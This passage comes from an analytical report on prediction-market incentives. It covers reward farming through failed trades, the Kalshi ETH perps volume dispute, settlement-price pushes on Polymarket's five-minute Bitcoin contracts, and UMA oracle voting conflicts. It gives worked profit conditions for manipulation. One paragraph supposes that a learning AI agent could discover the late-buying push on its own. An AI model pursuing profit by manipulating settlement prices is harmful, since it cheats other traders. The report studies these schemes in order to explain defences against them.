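Only the perps formula keeps lowering the score as the quote becomes more lopsided. Under the events formula, a maker with a 900–100 split would earn slightly more by dropping the smaller side. Gemini penalizes makers who leave one side empty, but not those who place only a token order there.

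Two-sided quoting isn't guaranteed to be useful at every price. Gemini applies the same two-sided rule to a contract whose midpoint is 98 cents, and notes that a maker who bids 97 cents for 100 contracts risks $97 to earn at most $3. The rule makes it harder to collect rewards by quoting only one side, but it may also drive away honest makers when an outcome is nearly certain.

The perps program also limited size. It counted only orders within 0.2 percent of the midpoint, sorted them into three tiers by distance, and gave each account credit for at most $100,000 per tier on each side. Such a cap stops one enormous order from taking most of a pool, which matters most when that order is unlikely to trade. But it also withholds pay for a useful service when the order has a real chance of trading. Like other per-account limits, it gives large makers a reason to open more accounts.

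Uptime rules address makers who quote only part of the time. The perps program measured the share of samples in which a maker had qualifying orders on both sides, and included it in the daily score. Polymarket then divided each market's pool in proportion to these daily scores, without first splitting it minute by minute. In the earlier example, the maker who quoted alone for eight quiet hours would have earned the same as each of the ten who quoted in busy hours, if their orders and trading records were otherwise alike. This removes the bonus for quiet hours, but also the extra pay for makers who quote when nobody else does.

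Gemini moved in the opposite direction by dropping its uptime minimum. An earlier version of its *Liquidity Rewards Program* gave no score to orders with insufficient uptime, but the November version pays for each minute separately. If nobody qualifies in a minute, Gemini keeps that minute's money, whereas Polymarket's formula for event markets spreads it over the day's other minutes. A Polymarket maker who qualified for only one minute would therefore receive the entire pool if nobody else qualified that day.

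To qualify, a maker in the perps program also had to account for at least 1 percent of all maker volume over the previous seven days. A larger share raised the maker's score, up to 25 percent. The minimum excluded makers whose orders never traded, however good those orders looked. But basing a liquidity reward partly on volume can again give makers a reason to trade with themselves.

### Rewards for orders that never completed a trade

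Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and completes the trades on a blockchain shortly afterward. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin et al., 2026) found that some makers posted orders that qualified for rewards, then deliberately made the trades fail after a taker matched the orders. In the profit formula above, this keeps the reward and removes nearly all the risk of a bad fill.

Shen and colleagues examined failed trades from August 2025 to August 2026 and compared the addresses behind deliberate failures with Polymarket's reward payments. They found that 1,567 of these addresses had received a total of $13,397.65 in liquidity rewards. In the clearest case, one address received $4,425.88 despite having 466 failed trades in three days and no completed ones. The operators are unidentified, and the findings do not show whether they used anything more advanced than a script.

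The total is tiny for a venue of Polymarket's size, about 1.3 percent of the $1 million it set aside for a single August promotion in some of its crypto markets. One address collected a third of the total, and the other 1,566 addresses averaged $5.73 each. Most of the people who made trades fail seem to have done so to escape losing bets, which was worth far more to them than the rewards.

The amount farmed could be higher or lower than $13,397.65. Some of the 1,567 addresses may also have quoted honestly, so part of the money may be legitimate. But the count covers only failures visible on the blockchain, and makers could have collected rewards through addresses the researchers didn't connect to any failed trade. The single address is stronger evidence because it had no completed trades that could have justified its payment. It also earned nearly $1,500 a day, which suggests the method could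 have cost Polymarket much more if many others had used it as effectively.

The rules about distance, balance and order age would not have excluded this address, since its orders could satisfy all of them. A rule that counted completed trades, like the volume requirement for perps, would have excluded it. Polymarket could also cancel the rewards on any order whose maker caused the trade to fail. That would require working out who caused each failure, but it wouldn't give honest makers a new reason to increase their volume.

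### The dispute over Kalshi's ether perps

In September 2026, users of the social network X accused Kalshi of faking much of the volume in its perps on ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. *Kalshi Accused Of Faking Crypto Trading Volume* (Nuwwarah, 2026) reports that, by the critics' count, trades of exactly $5,500 made up roughly half of recent volume. The suggested motive was to make Kalshi look like a large crypto venue and so raise its value to investors.

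The news site The Defiant then examined 120,000 perps trades from Kalshi's public feed in *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026). It found that nearly half had the same dollar size, and that these trades made up 63 percent of the total dollar value. The critics' basic observation was therefore correct, but people disagreed about what had produced the pattern.

Kalshi (2026) replied on September 22 that a maker had been meeting the terms of a liquidity program. Kalshi pays makers a flat fee for keeping orders of a minimum size in the book. In its example, a trading firm receives $100,000 a month for offering to buy and sell at least $5,000 worth of a contract, at prices no more than 0.1 percent apart, for 95 percent of every hour. A maker with these duties would have good reason to keep posting orders of the same size, and if takers filled each order completely, the result would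 be a long series of identical trades.

Kalshi also said that hundreds of separate traders had taken the maker's orders and had made money fairly consistently, while the maker had lost it. It argued that this was a sign of genuine disagreement over prices. The maker had to stay in the market, so faster traders could take its orders before it updated them. Kalshi added that it blocks traders from matching with their own orders and watches for partners who trade back and forth.

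The repeated size barely helps distinguish the two explanations, because a program maker and a wash trader could both produce it. Kalshi's description of the profits and losses is more informative. Two accounts trading back and forth at similar prices would normally show no steady winner, whereas a slow maker facing faster takers would lose repeatedly. But an owner who controlled accounts on both sides could also lose steadily in one and gain the same amount in the others. This is less likely with hundreds of takers, particularly on a venue that verifies its customers' identities. Ruling it out would require checking who owned the accounts, which can't be done from a public list of trades alone.

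### Do liquidity payments remove the reason to wash trade?

Kalshi also claimed more generally that because its payments reward only waiting orders, they give traders no incentive to wash trade. This is correct for the flat fee by itself. A maker who has met the terms receives the same $100,000 whether it makes ten trades or ten thousand, so one more fake trade earns nothing. If the trade also costs a fee, the maker loses money on it.

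But since July, Kalshi had been refunding all perps trading fees at the end of each month to self-clearing members, who trade directly instead of through a broker. The terms prevent members from getting back more than they paid, so they can't profit from the refund alone. However, as at dYdX, a full refund removes most of the cost of wash trading, so even a small outside benefit could make it worthwhile for two such members. If the critics were right that high volume could raise Kalshi's value, Kalshi itself would benefit from the added volume. This incentive isn't evidence that Kalshi or its members acted on it.

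Other programs combine the two kinds of payment more directly. A maker just short of Polymarket's 1 percent requirement for perps could unlock a liquidity reward with a little extra volume, so the requirement creates the same temptation as a threshold bonus. Polymarket tried to prevent this by not counting trades within one account or between accounts it knew had the same owner. At Gemini, an order can earn a liquidity reward while it waits and a maker rebate when it trades, so self-trading stays unprofitable only if the rebate is below the taker's fee.

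Venues can remove some of these opportunities by checking who is on each side of a trade. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program* rewards some trades on combined bets, but not trades between two members of the program. An owner could still get around this rule by trading with a second account that hasn't joined.

According to Larsen and colleagues, CFTC staff asked for a similar analysis in their August letter on prediction-market incentives, telling exchanges to work out which trading behavior each incentive might encourage and to set their surveillance to look for it. For perps, that would mean considering the flat fee and the fee refund together. The flat fee gives a maker no reason to fake trades, and the refund doesn't pay anyone to make them, but together they can support a large amount of trading at almost no cost to the traders.

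Much of that trading could be genuine. Suppose a maker loses 0.01 percent of the value of each trade to faster takers, or 55 cents on $5,500. A payment of $100,000 would cover these losses on $1 billion of trades in a month. If takers also had their fees refunded, they could keep the whole 55 cents. A fee of 0.02 percent would cost them $1.10 and make the trade a loss. No one in this example trades with themselves, and both sides take real risk. But the exchange is indirectly paying for the volume, and some of it would probably disappear if the payments stopped.

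## Contracts that settle on a market price

Anyone can move the price of Bitcoin, at least briefly, by buying or selling it, whereas trading contracts on an election doesn't change who wins. A trader who holds a contract on Bitcoin's price can therefore buy Bitcoin just before the deadline to raise the settlement price, which determines what the contract pays. The resulting payout still follows the contract's terms.

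Older schemes for manipulating futures relied on physical delivery. A trader bought so much of a commodity that people who had promised to deliver it had to pay whatever the trader asked. Cash settlement rules this out, but in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, Kumar and Seppi (1990; final version 1992) showed that traders with no special knowledge of an asset can still expect to profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move its price. The profit shrinks to zero as more manipulators compete, though their trading still affects the market's liquidity. In a later model, presented in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, Zhang (2021) found that this kind of manipulation can leave everyone worse off, including the manipulators.

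The problem extends beyond theory and crypto. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) reports that in 2013 India's securities regulator identified a case of alleged manipulation of the settlement price of single-stock futures.

### When a push pays

Call the late trade in the asset a push. For a contract that pays $1 or nothing, a push is profitable on average when

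contracts held × $1 × increase in the chance of winning > cost of the push

The cost is whatever the trader loses by buying the asset and selling it afterward, plus fees. The price of the contracts doesn't matter at this point because the trader has already paid it.

In an example with invented numbers, a trader holds 20,000 contracts that pay $1 each if Bitcoin ends above its starting price. Ten seconds before the deadline, Bitcoin is slightly below that price and the contracts have a 40 percent chance of winning. The trader buys $1 million of Bitcoin, which raises the chance to 65 percent. The price then falls back, so the trader resells the Bitcoin for $300 less than it cost and pays $400 in fees. These trades add 20,000 × $0.25 = $5,000 to the expected payout and cost $700, for an average gain of $4,300. With fewer than 2,800 contracts, the same trades would lose money on average.

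The all-or-nothing payout makes small pushes worthwhile. An ordinary futures contract pays in proportion to the price. If the push raised the settlement price by 0.05 percent, a trader with futures on $1 million of Bitcoin would gain only $500, less than the push cost. An all-or-nothing contract can go from paying nothing to paying $1 when a one-cent rise takes the price past the starting price.

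Market makers' reactions limit the strategy. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models market makers in the asset who know that a late buyer may be pushing the price rather than acting on news. They therefore raise their prices less after a late purchase, so each push works less well when pushes are common. This caution also hurts contract holders who never push. If the price dips, late purchases by ordinary buyers lift it less, so it is less likely to recover before settlement. In the model's worked example, an ordinary trader still pays 50 cents for a contract, but its chance of winning falls from 50 to 47 percent.

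Dai and colleagues note that earlier research on prediction markets mostly found manipulation harmless. That research largely concerned attempts to distort a contract's own price. Other traders could profit by correcting the distortion, and an outside event still decided the payout. When a contract settles on a distorted market price, later trades cannot reverse the payout.

### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

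On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether Bitcoin will be at or above its current price in five minutes. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Traders buy Up or Down contracts, and the correct ones pay $1. The Bitcoin prices come from Chainlink, an oracle, which is a service that supplies contracts with outside data. Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges. Until August, Polymarket used a single reading at the start of each round and another at the end.

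Combining prices from several exchanges gives limited protection against manipulation. Traders quickly close price gaps between exchanges, so a large purchase on Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, soon affects the combined price too. Dai and colleagues found that Binance's price ended on the same side of the starting price as the official result in about 85 percent of rounds. The mismatches occurred when Bitcoin had moved little.

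In the version of their study dated November 23, 2026, they compare trading on Binance in three periods:

| Period | Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts |
|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8, 2025 | none |
| October 9, 2025, to February 11, 2026 | fifteen minutes and four hours |
| February 12 to April 8, 2026 | five minutes, fifteen minutes and four hours |

In the median five-minute round, about 105,000 contracts changed hands, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Even so small a market could affect Bitcoin, because a trader who wants to move the settlement price only has to outweigh the last few seconds of trading, not all five minutes.

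Once the five-minute contract existed, the gap between takers' purchases and sales on Binance widened in the last ten seconds of each round. Relative to the rest of the round, it was about 50 percent larger than in the first period. The price also moved 15 percent more in those seconds, and about a tenth of the move reversed within the next ten seconds, which did not happen in the first period. The reversal matters because real news should change a price for longer, whereas a purchase made only to win a contract gives nobody else a reason to keep paying more.

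A change in late trading after February could have had some other cause, so comparing rounds within the same period gives better evidence. In about 6 percent of those rounds, the Up contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small move in Bitcoin's price could decide the result. The late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. Someone trading Bitcoin for unrelated reasons would have little reason to trade more heavily when a Polymarket contract was undecided.

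### Overturned results

Dai and colleagues identified the rounds most likely to contain a push by dividing the gap between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second gap earlier in the same round. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. The final gap in these rounds averaged $1.7 million. A disproportionate share of these rounds occurred at night and on weekends, when the order book is thinner and a given sum moves the price further.

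In these rounds, a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning ten seconds before the end lost 34 percent of the time when the large late trade went against it, compared with 1 percent in normal rounds. When the odds were nearly even, the slight underdog won 65 percent of the time if the large late trade favored it, compared with 41 percent in normal rounds.

The 34 percent figure represents about 104 upsets in 304 rounds, and it doesn't show why people made the trades. Any large purchase tends to raise the price, so large late trades against the favorite would cause some upsets even without manipulation. Another 300 late trades in the same group of rounds supported the favorite. A manipulator has little reason to pay to move the price toward a side that is almost certain to win, so many of the trades in this group may have had nothing to do with Polymarket. The figure is good evidence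 that late trades could decide these contracts, but the reversals and the concentration in undecided rounds are better evidence of manipulation.

### Who gained, and how the study chose them

Dai and colleagues used Polymarket's blockchain records to calculate the gains and losses of every wallet, or blockchain account. They called a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated rounds and gained at least $2,000 overall in those rounds. They identified makers by their trading habits and classed everyone else as retail, meaning ordinary small traders.

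| Group | Wallets | Manipulated rounds | Normal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The makers' loss doesn't fit the model neatly, because in the model they profit from ordinary traders' worse odds. In practice, makers withdrew many of their orders near the end of undecided rounds, which probably kept the loss small.

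These figures leave out Polymarket's fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin. The 821 wallets gained about $5,100 per manipulated round, while the late trades averaged $1.7 million. If the same people made those trades, losses and fees totaling 0.3 percent of the Bitcoin they bought and resold would have erased the gain. Their profit depends heavily on the exchange fees they paid.

A more serious objection is that the study identified manipulators by their profits. Among 243,000 wallets, some will win repeatedly by luck. A group chosen for its gains must have gained, and the remaining traders must have lost, because on these contracts one trader's gain is another's loss. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could pass their test through luck or unrelated information. They stress that the group only broke even in normal rounds, but lucky winners would probably have done about the same.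 They also tried twenty combinations of cutoffs, which gave totals between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but every combination selected wallets by profit.

One of their later checks gives a rough idea of how much luck and ordinary skill could contribute. They applied the same profit rule to data from after August, when Polymarket had changed its settlement method, and chose the rounds by order flow over the whole last minute. The rule selected 184 wallets with $1.1 million in gains, or about $500 per selected round, a tenth of what the 821 wallets gained per round. The comparison isn't exact, because trading was lighter by then and the old settlement method left more to chance in the last seconds, but it suggests that selection alone doesn't explain most of the $8.2 million. A cleaner test would choose the wallets from half of the rounds and measure their profits in the other half.

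The Binance records don't identify traders, so nobody outside the exchange can tell whether the people who made the late trades also owned the wallets that gained. The study also doesn't show who or what ran those wallets, and several could have had the same owner. Trading at all hours, timed to the second, suggests software, but a fixed script could do this without an autonomous agent.

An agent that learns by trial and error could also find the strategy if it had access to both markets and its score included profits from both. Five-minute rounds would give it 288 chances a day to learn that buying Bitcoin late in a round makes its Up contracts win more often.

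### Could the late trades have been hedges?

Makers who sell Up contracts lose money if Bitcoin rises, so they might hedge by buying Bitcoin. If many hedged at the last moment, their purchases could push the price above its starting level without anyone intending it.

The sums involved make this explanation very unlikely. In rounds with an upward push, makers as a group owed payouts on about 1,350 more Up contracts than they held when the last ten seconds began, so they could lose at most about $1,400. Buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin to protect against that loss would make no sense. The timing doesn't fit either, because makers built up their positions steadily, while the Bitcoin purchases came almost entirely at the end.

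Dai and colleagues put more weight on the near-certain rounds. When a contract is almost sure to win or lose, small changes in Bitcoin's price barely affect its value, so makers have hardly anything to hedge. This argument is weaker if many late trades in those rounds had no connection to Polymarket. But together with the size and timing of the trades, it makes hedging by makers unlikely to be the main cause.

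A trade that moves a settlement price may still be legal, as a US court found in the case of the trading firm DRW.

### Lengthening the contract

A push can change the result only if the price is already close to the starting level. Bitcoin has more time to move away from that level over a longer period, so a push of the same size is less likely to matter. Bitcoin typically moved 0.058 percent in five minutes and 0.108 percent in fifteen, according to Dai and colleagues. A fifteen-minute contract was therefore roughly half as likely to end with the price close enough for a push to change the result. Fifteen-minute contracts also settle a third as often, so they offer about a sixth as many opportunities, though more money may depend on each one.

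Evidence from before February 2026 fits this reasoning. When fifteen-minute contracts settled, late order flow rose by only about 7 percent, compared with 50 percent for the five-minute contract, and the extra trading had no detectable effect on prices. The fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of the group at the time, so low stakes can't explain the difference.

After February, someone may have been pushing fifteen-minute contracts as well. Every third five-minute round ended at the same moment as a fifteen-minute contract. In 132 of these shared endings, only the fifteen-minute contract was still close to even. The late rise in order flow was about three times as large in these cases as when neither contract was close, and more of the price move reversed afterward. Pushes may have been rare before February partly because few traders had adopted the strategy, not only because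 fifteen minutes was too long. The study's conclusion that manipulation was largely absent from the longer contract relies mainly on data from before February.

### Settling on an average

Polymarket kept the five-minute contract but changed its settlement price. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. Polymarket announced the change on July 30. From August 7, it used the time-weighted average price over a short window instead of the price at one instant. The window for the five-minute contract was 30 seconds at first and 60 seconds from August 14.

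Suppose a trader pushes Bitcoin's price up by $60 for the last ten seconds before a contract settles. If the contract uses a single reading at the end, the settlement price rises by the full $60. With a 60-second average, the prices from the other 50 seconds are unchanged, so the settlement price rises by only $60 × 10/60 = $10. To raise that average by $60, the trader would have to push the price up by $360 for those ten seconds or hold the $60 increase for the whole minute.

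Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. The table shows how often underdogs won when a large trade in the last ten seconds supported them, and how often equally weak underdogs won in normal rounds. The researchers measured the favorite's chance of winning ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one.

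| Favorite's chance | Before, late push | Before, normal | After, late push | After, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

After the change, pushing the price late in a round no longer helped the underdog. In the closest rounds, the underdog won less often than usual, perhaps because some traders buy after the price falls, when the average is already settled. The extra order flow in undecided rounds and the price reversals also disappeared.

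The same profit rule identified 921 wallets from the days before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds, and they made $8,000 in the equally long period afterward, when only 323 of them were still trading the contract. Wallets chosen for past profits usually do worse later, even if nothing else changes. The order flow and the results of the rounds don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that averaging worked. News coverage three weeks before the new rule may also have deterred some traders.

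### What averaging leaves open

Averaging makes it more expensive to move the settlement price but doesn't limit what a trader can gain by moving it. Someone with enough contracts could still profit by moving the price throughout the minute. Dai and colleagues looked for this by selecting the rounds with the most lopsided trading over the last 60 seconds. When that trading went against a favorite with at least a 90 percent chance, the favorite lost 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent in normal rounds. But real news also causes lopsided trading and upsets. Traders' combined winnings were about the same in these rounds ($5,700) as in others ($5,600), and the extra trading wasn't concentrated in undecided rounds. Widespread manipulation over the full minute therefore seems unlikely, though the data can't exclude occasional cases.

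Bitcoin is also an easy asset to protect because so many people trade it. The same 60-second window would give much less protection to a small coin whose price one trader can hold up for minutes, as a trader did with the token of the crypto exchange Mango Markets in 2022. A venue that lists contracts on dozens of coins may therefore need to set the window separately for each.

Settling on an average price can give fast software a small advantage. Ten seconds before the end, five-sixths of the prices in the average are already known, so an agent that keeps a running calculation can often tell who will win before slower traders can. This distorts nothing, but the agent can take money from people whose orders are out of date. Polymarket's traders seem to have adjusted, since the share of trading in the last ten seconds fell from 6.7 percent to 1.0 percent.

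Other exchanges use related methods. CME, a large US futures exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on an average of trade prices over the last 30 seconds or the last minute, with larger trades given more weight. Nasdaq's all-or-nothing options on its Nasdaq-100 index, which the SEC approved in April 2026, run for a week or longer and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction. The auction combines many people's orders into one price for each stock, so a manipulator has to outweigh all of them at once. By law, US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

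Dai and colleagues also suggest limiting how many contracts a trader can hold, which would directly reduce the gain from a push. In the invented example above, a limit of 2,500 contracts would make the push lose money. But like the per-account caps on rewards, the limit works only if the venue can tell which accounts have the same owner. Dai and colleagues couldn't tell which of Polymarket's 243,155 wallets shared an owner, so they had to treat each one as a separate trader.

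## Contracts that settle on wording, votes or blockchain transfers

Most prediction-market contracts have no price feed to settle them, so somebody has to read the contract's text, compare it with what happened and declare a result. A trader can therefore profit when the text means something other than what most people assume, or by voting on how to interpret it. Settlement also takes time, and traders can keep buying and selling after the event is over. On Polymarket, some traders found a way to back out of trades they had already lost.

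### How UMA settles a question

Polymarket writes rules for each market that name a deadline and the sources that count. The title only describes the question, and the rules determine who gets paid. Polymarket leaves the decision itself to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on disputed answers. Documentation from Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs* describe the steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is right gets the bond back plus a reward, and one who is wrong or too early loses it.
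2. Anyone can dispute the answer within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
3. After a first dispute, someone makes a second proposal, which others can dispute in the same way.
4. A second dispute sends the question to a vote. For a day or two beforehand, people submit evidence and argue in UMA's chat server.
5. Holders who have staked their tokens, meaning locked them up with UMA, vote secretly for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. Each token counts as one vote, and an answer needs the support of 65 percent of all staked tokens. If no answer gets that much, the question goes to another round.

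A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days in total to settle. Voters who miss the vote or back a losing answer forfeit 0.1 percent of their stake to the winning side. Voters can also answer that a proposal came too early. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that premature proposals caused more than half of the disputes in its Polymarket data, so most disputes probably involve impatience rather than a clever reading of the rules.

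UMA has no outside record to check the vote against. It treats the majority's answer as correct, so voters gain by predicting how others will vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which judges win by choosing the face that the other judges will choose. The method works when the truth is obvious, because voters expect each other to vote for it. When a contract's wording is vague, they have much less basis for predicting each other's votes.

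### The Zelensky suit dispute

On May 22, 2025, Polymarket opened a market on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In late June the Ukrainian president, who usually wore military-style clothes, came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, 404 Media reported. The New York Post and an official Polymarket account both called the outfit a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. But an identical market had resolved to No in May, even though Zelenskyy had worn a similar black outfit while that market was open.

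The question went through every stage of UMA's process. According to Bankless, a crypto newsletter, traders challenged a Yes proposal and proposed No, which other traders then challenged. After nine days, UMA's voters settled on No. By then the market had $242 million in trading volume, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

People who bought Yes expected Zelensky to dress formally, and he did. But the contract's payout depended on how UMA's voters interpreted the word "suit." A trader who had looked up the May ruling had good reason to buy No, even while the photographs seemed to support Yes. Careful research into how a contract settles is hard to call gaming, although the buyers of Yes had reason to feel cheated.

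The verdict would be different if voters had chosen No because they owned No contracts. During the dispute, The Defiant reported that it was unclear who was behind the push to reject the suit claim. Craig, writing for the crypto news site DL News, quoted an argument in the voters' defense that they had "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" to protect the system's long-run health.

Polymarket can also add to a market's text after trading has begun. Its documentation allows notes of "additional context" if they don't change the fundamental intent of the question. One such note decided a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, as Devor (2026) reported in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. At the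 end of the month, Polymarket declared there was no "consensus of credible reporting." Dozens of UMA voters then switched sides, and the market resolved to No.

A similar note on June 1 affected a market about whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, had sold any bitcoin in May. Polymarket wrote that confirmation after the market's time frame did not qualify. UMA's voters upheld No, and one trader complained that they had been "forced to ratify" a changed rule, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Notes like these make votes easier to predict, but they also let Polymarket add to a contract's text after a trader has bought it.

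A contract can avoid vague wording by relying on a single outside source, but then whoever controls that source may be able to decide the payout. One Polymarket contract depends on activity in the bitcoin wallets that Arkham, a private data firm, attributes to Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Traders had challenged two proposed Yes answers by early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. This was an ordinary dispute without tampering, but Arkham might change the result by relabeling a wallet for its own reasons, and an intruder in its database might do so for money.

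### Voters who hold positions

UMA's published penalties apply to missed votes and losing votes. They don't apply to voters who own the contract they are judging. Voting for one's own bet, whatever the evidence, is profitable on average when

contracts held × $1 × increase in the chance of winning > penalty + loss on the voter's tokens

Suppose a voter has staked $500,000 of UMA and holds 20,000 contracts that would pay $1 each. The penalty for backing a losing answer is $500. Even if the voter paid it every time, the vote would only need to raise the chance of the contracts paying out by 2.5 percentage points to cover the cost.

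UMA acknowledges that the penalty is small and relies mainly on the value of the tokens as a deterrent. Staked tokens stay locked for a week, so if a corrupt result caused the price to collapse, the voters responsible couldn't sell in time. In the example, a 10 percent fall would cost the voter $50,000, more than the $20,000 payout. This should deter large holders from backing an obvious lie. But a debatable ruling on a jacket gives nobody a clear reason to sell UMA, so a voter would lose little beyond the $500. Liu and colleagues also object that the loss in token value isn't tied to what someone can gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lose.

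UMA also argues that an attacker would have to acquire 65 percent of all its tokens. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, so 65 percent would have cost about $30 million at that price, though buying so many would have pushed the price up. But the voting threshold counts only staked tokens, so an attack could cost less. Other voters also want to be on the winning side, so an attacker may not need to own all the votes required to win.

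This may have happened in March 2025, in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled it as Yes, although the two countries had reached no agreement. The *SoK* survey cites the case when it warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer. Unlike the suit, the deal left little room for interpretation, so it is better evidence that a vote can produce a wrong result.

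Voters often have bets on the questions they decide. In Barron's, Devor examined a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. In every case they voted the way they had bet. According to The Defiant, The Wall Street Journal found that voters had a stake in the outcome in only about one in five disputes. The two analyses may have used different periods or methods of linking voters to trading accounts, so the true share of disputes in which voters have bets is uncertain. The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

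Voting the same way as one's bet also doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who honestly reads a text as No has a reason to both buy No and vote No. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed the results. An older DL News count supports this: the winning answer got at least 95 percent of the vote in 26 of 30 disputes. But majorities that large may also come from voters following each other. DL News saw a conversation in which one token holder admitted voting against their own view of the facts.

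The secret ballot does little to prevent this because voters can announce their choices. In the Trump–Xi market, the odds of Yes climbed as high as 96.5 percent after a voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced support for Yes in the chat server, but Yes eventually lost. A voter with that much influence could profit whatever the final result by buying contracts before such an announcement and selling them afterward. Barron's doesn't report that this voter did so.

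### Attempts to improve the vote

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit who may propose answers in a given market. The list of approved proposers, which doesn't affect who votes, is restricted to those who have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with at least 95 percent correct. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent compared with August, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Comparing two months provides only weak evidence, but such a drop is to be expected if most disputes come from careless proposals.

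Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 percent of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous year. But the 230 contracts settled through disputes in April 2026 had more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Outlook Money. In June, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) described a single market held up by disagreement over the word "permanent."

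Kalshi decides every result itself, which avoids the problem of conflicted voters but means its customers have to trust the company. It says it tries to write contracts that cover every possible scenario. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA either.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a wrong answer and use them to compensate traders. The system would accept a disputed market only if the stake needed to control the vote was at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. In a simulation using Polymarket and UMA records, 99 percent of the accepted markets needed no more than about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters, under the paper's middle assumption about the cost of checking evidence. An appeal could have helped in the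 mineral-deal case, where the vote contradicted public facts, but a reviewer asked about Zelensky's jacket would have had the same trouble as the voters.

### Trading after the result is known

Polymarket stops trading only when a market resolves, which can be long after the outcome is known. In 2024, news outlets called the US presidential election before 11 a.m. on the Wednesday, but Fortune (2024) reported that winners had to wait for UMA's process to collect. In the suit market, more than 57 percent of the volume, or about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should have settled, when people were betting on how UMA would vote.

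In October 2026, Wired reported on more than $600 million of trading in two Polymarket election markets, mostly in contracts on long-shot candidates who lost. Slashdot summarized the report under the headline *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), but the summary gives this figure as the markets' volume, which may include trades made before the races ended.

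Late trading is often harmless. Someone who owns a winning contract may prefer 99 cents now to $1 in a few days. The buyer earns a cent for waiting and for accepting the risk of a wrong settlement, and breaks even if one contract in a hundred fails to pay. A fast agent can also fill an old order from someone who hasn't heard the news, but anyone who posts orders takes that risk, and the trade doesn't misuse a payment or settlement rule.

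Losing contracts create a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues point out that once the truth is clear, someone can buy them for almost nothing and then try to get the oracle to declare them winners. At two cents each, 100,000 contracts cost $2,000 and would pay $100,000 after a false result. With a 2 percent chance of success, the purchase breaks even on average, before counting the cost of influencing the vote.

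The trades that Wired described look more like wash trading. Hardly anyone has a genuine reason to trade large amounts of a contract on a candidate who has already lost. But such a contract suits a wash trader because its price is unlikely to move much, so trading it back and forth carries little risk. The trades are also cheap if a program counts contracts rather than dollars. A million contracts at a tenth of a cent each cost $1,000 and count as much as a million at 99 cents.

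Researchers quoted by Wired identified $284 million in questionable trades linked to Ethiopia's election. In a Romanian election market, they flagged 99.6 percent of the volume in some periods as suspected wash trading. Wired suggests that some account holders may have hoped high activity would qualify them for a future giveaway of crypto tokens. Polymarket said of the Ethiopian trades that it had "immediately flagged this activity" and blocked the accounts, but it didn't explain why the trading had gone on for months.

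The late timing therefore matters mainly because it makes fake volume cheaper. A venue could stop counting trades toward rewards once someone has proposed an answer, while still letting owners sell their contracts. Stopping trade altogether would leave people unable to sell during a dispute. It would also require someone to decide when the result became known, and in the case of the suit, traders disagreed about that.

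### Trades that fail after a match

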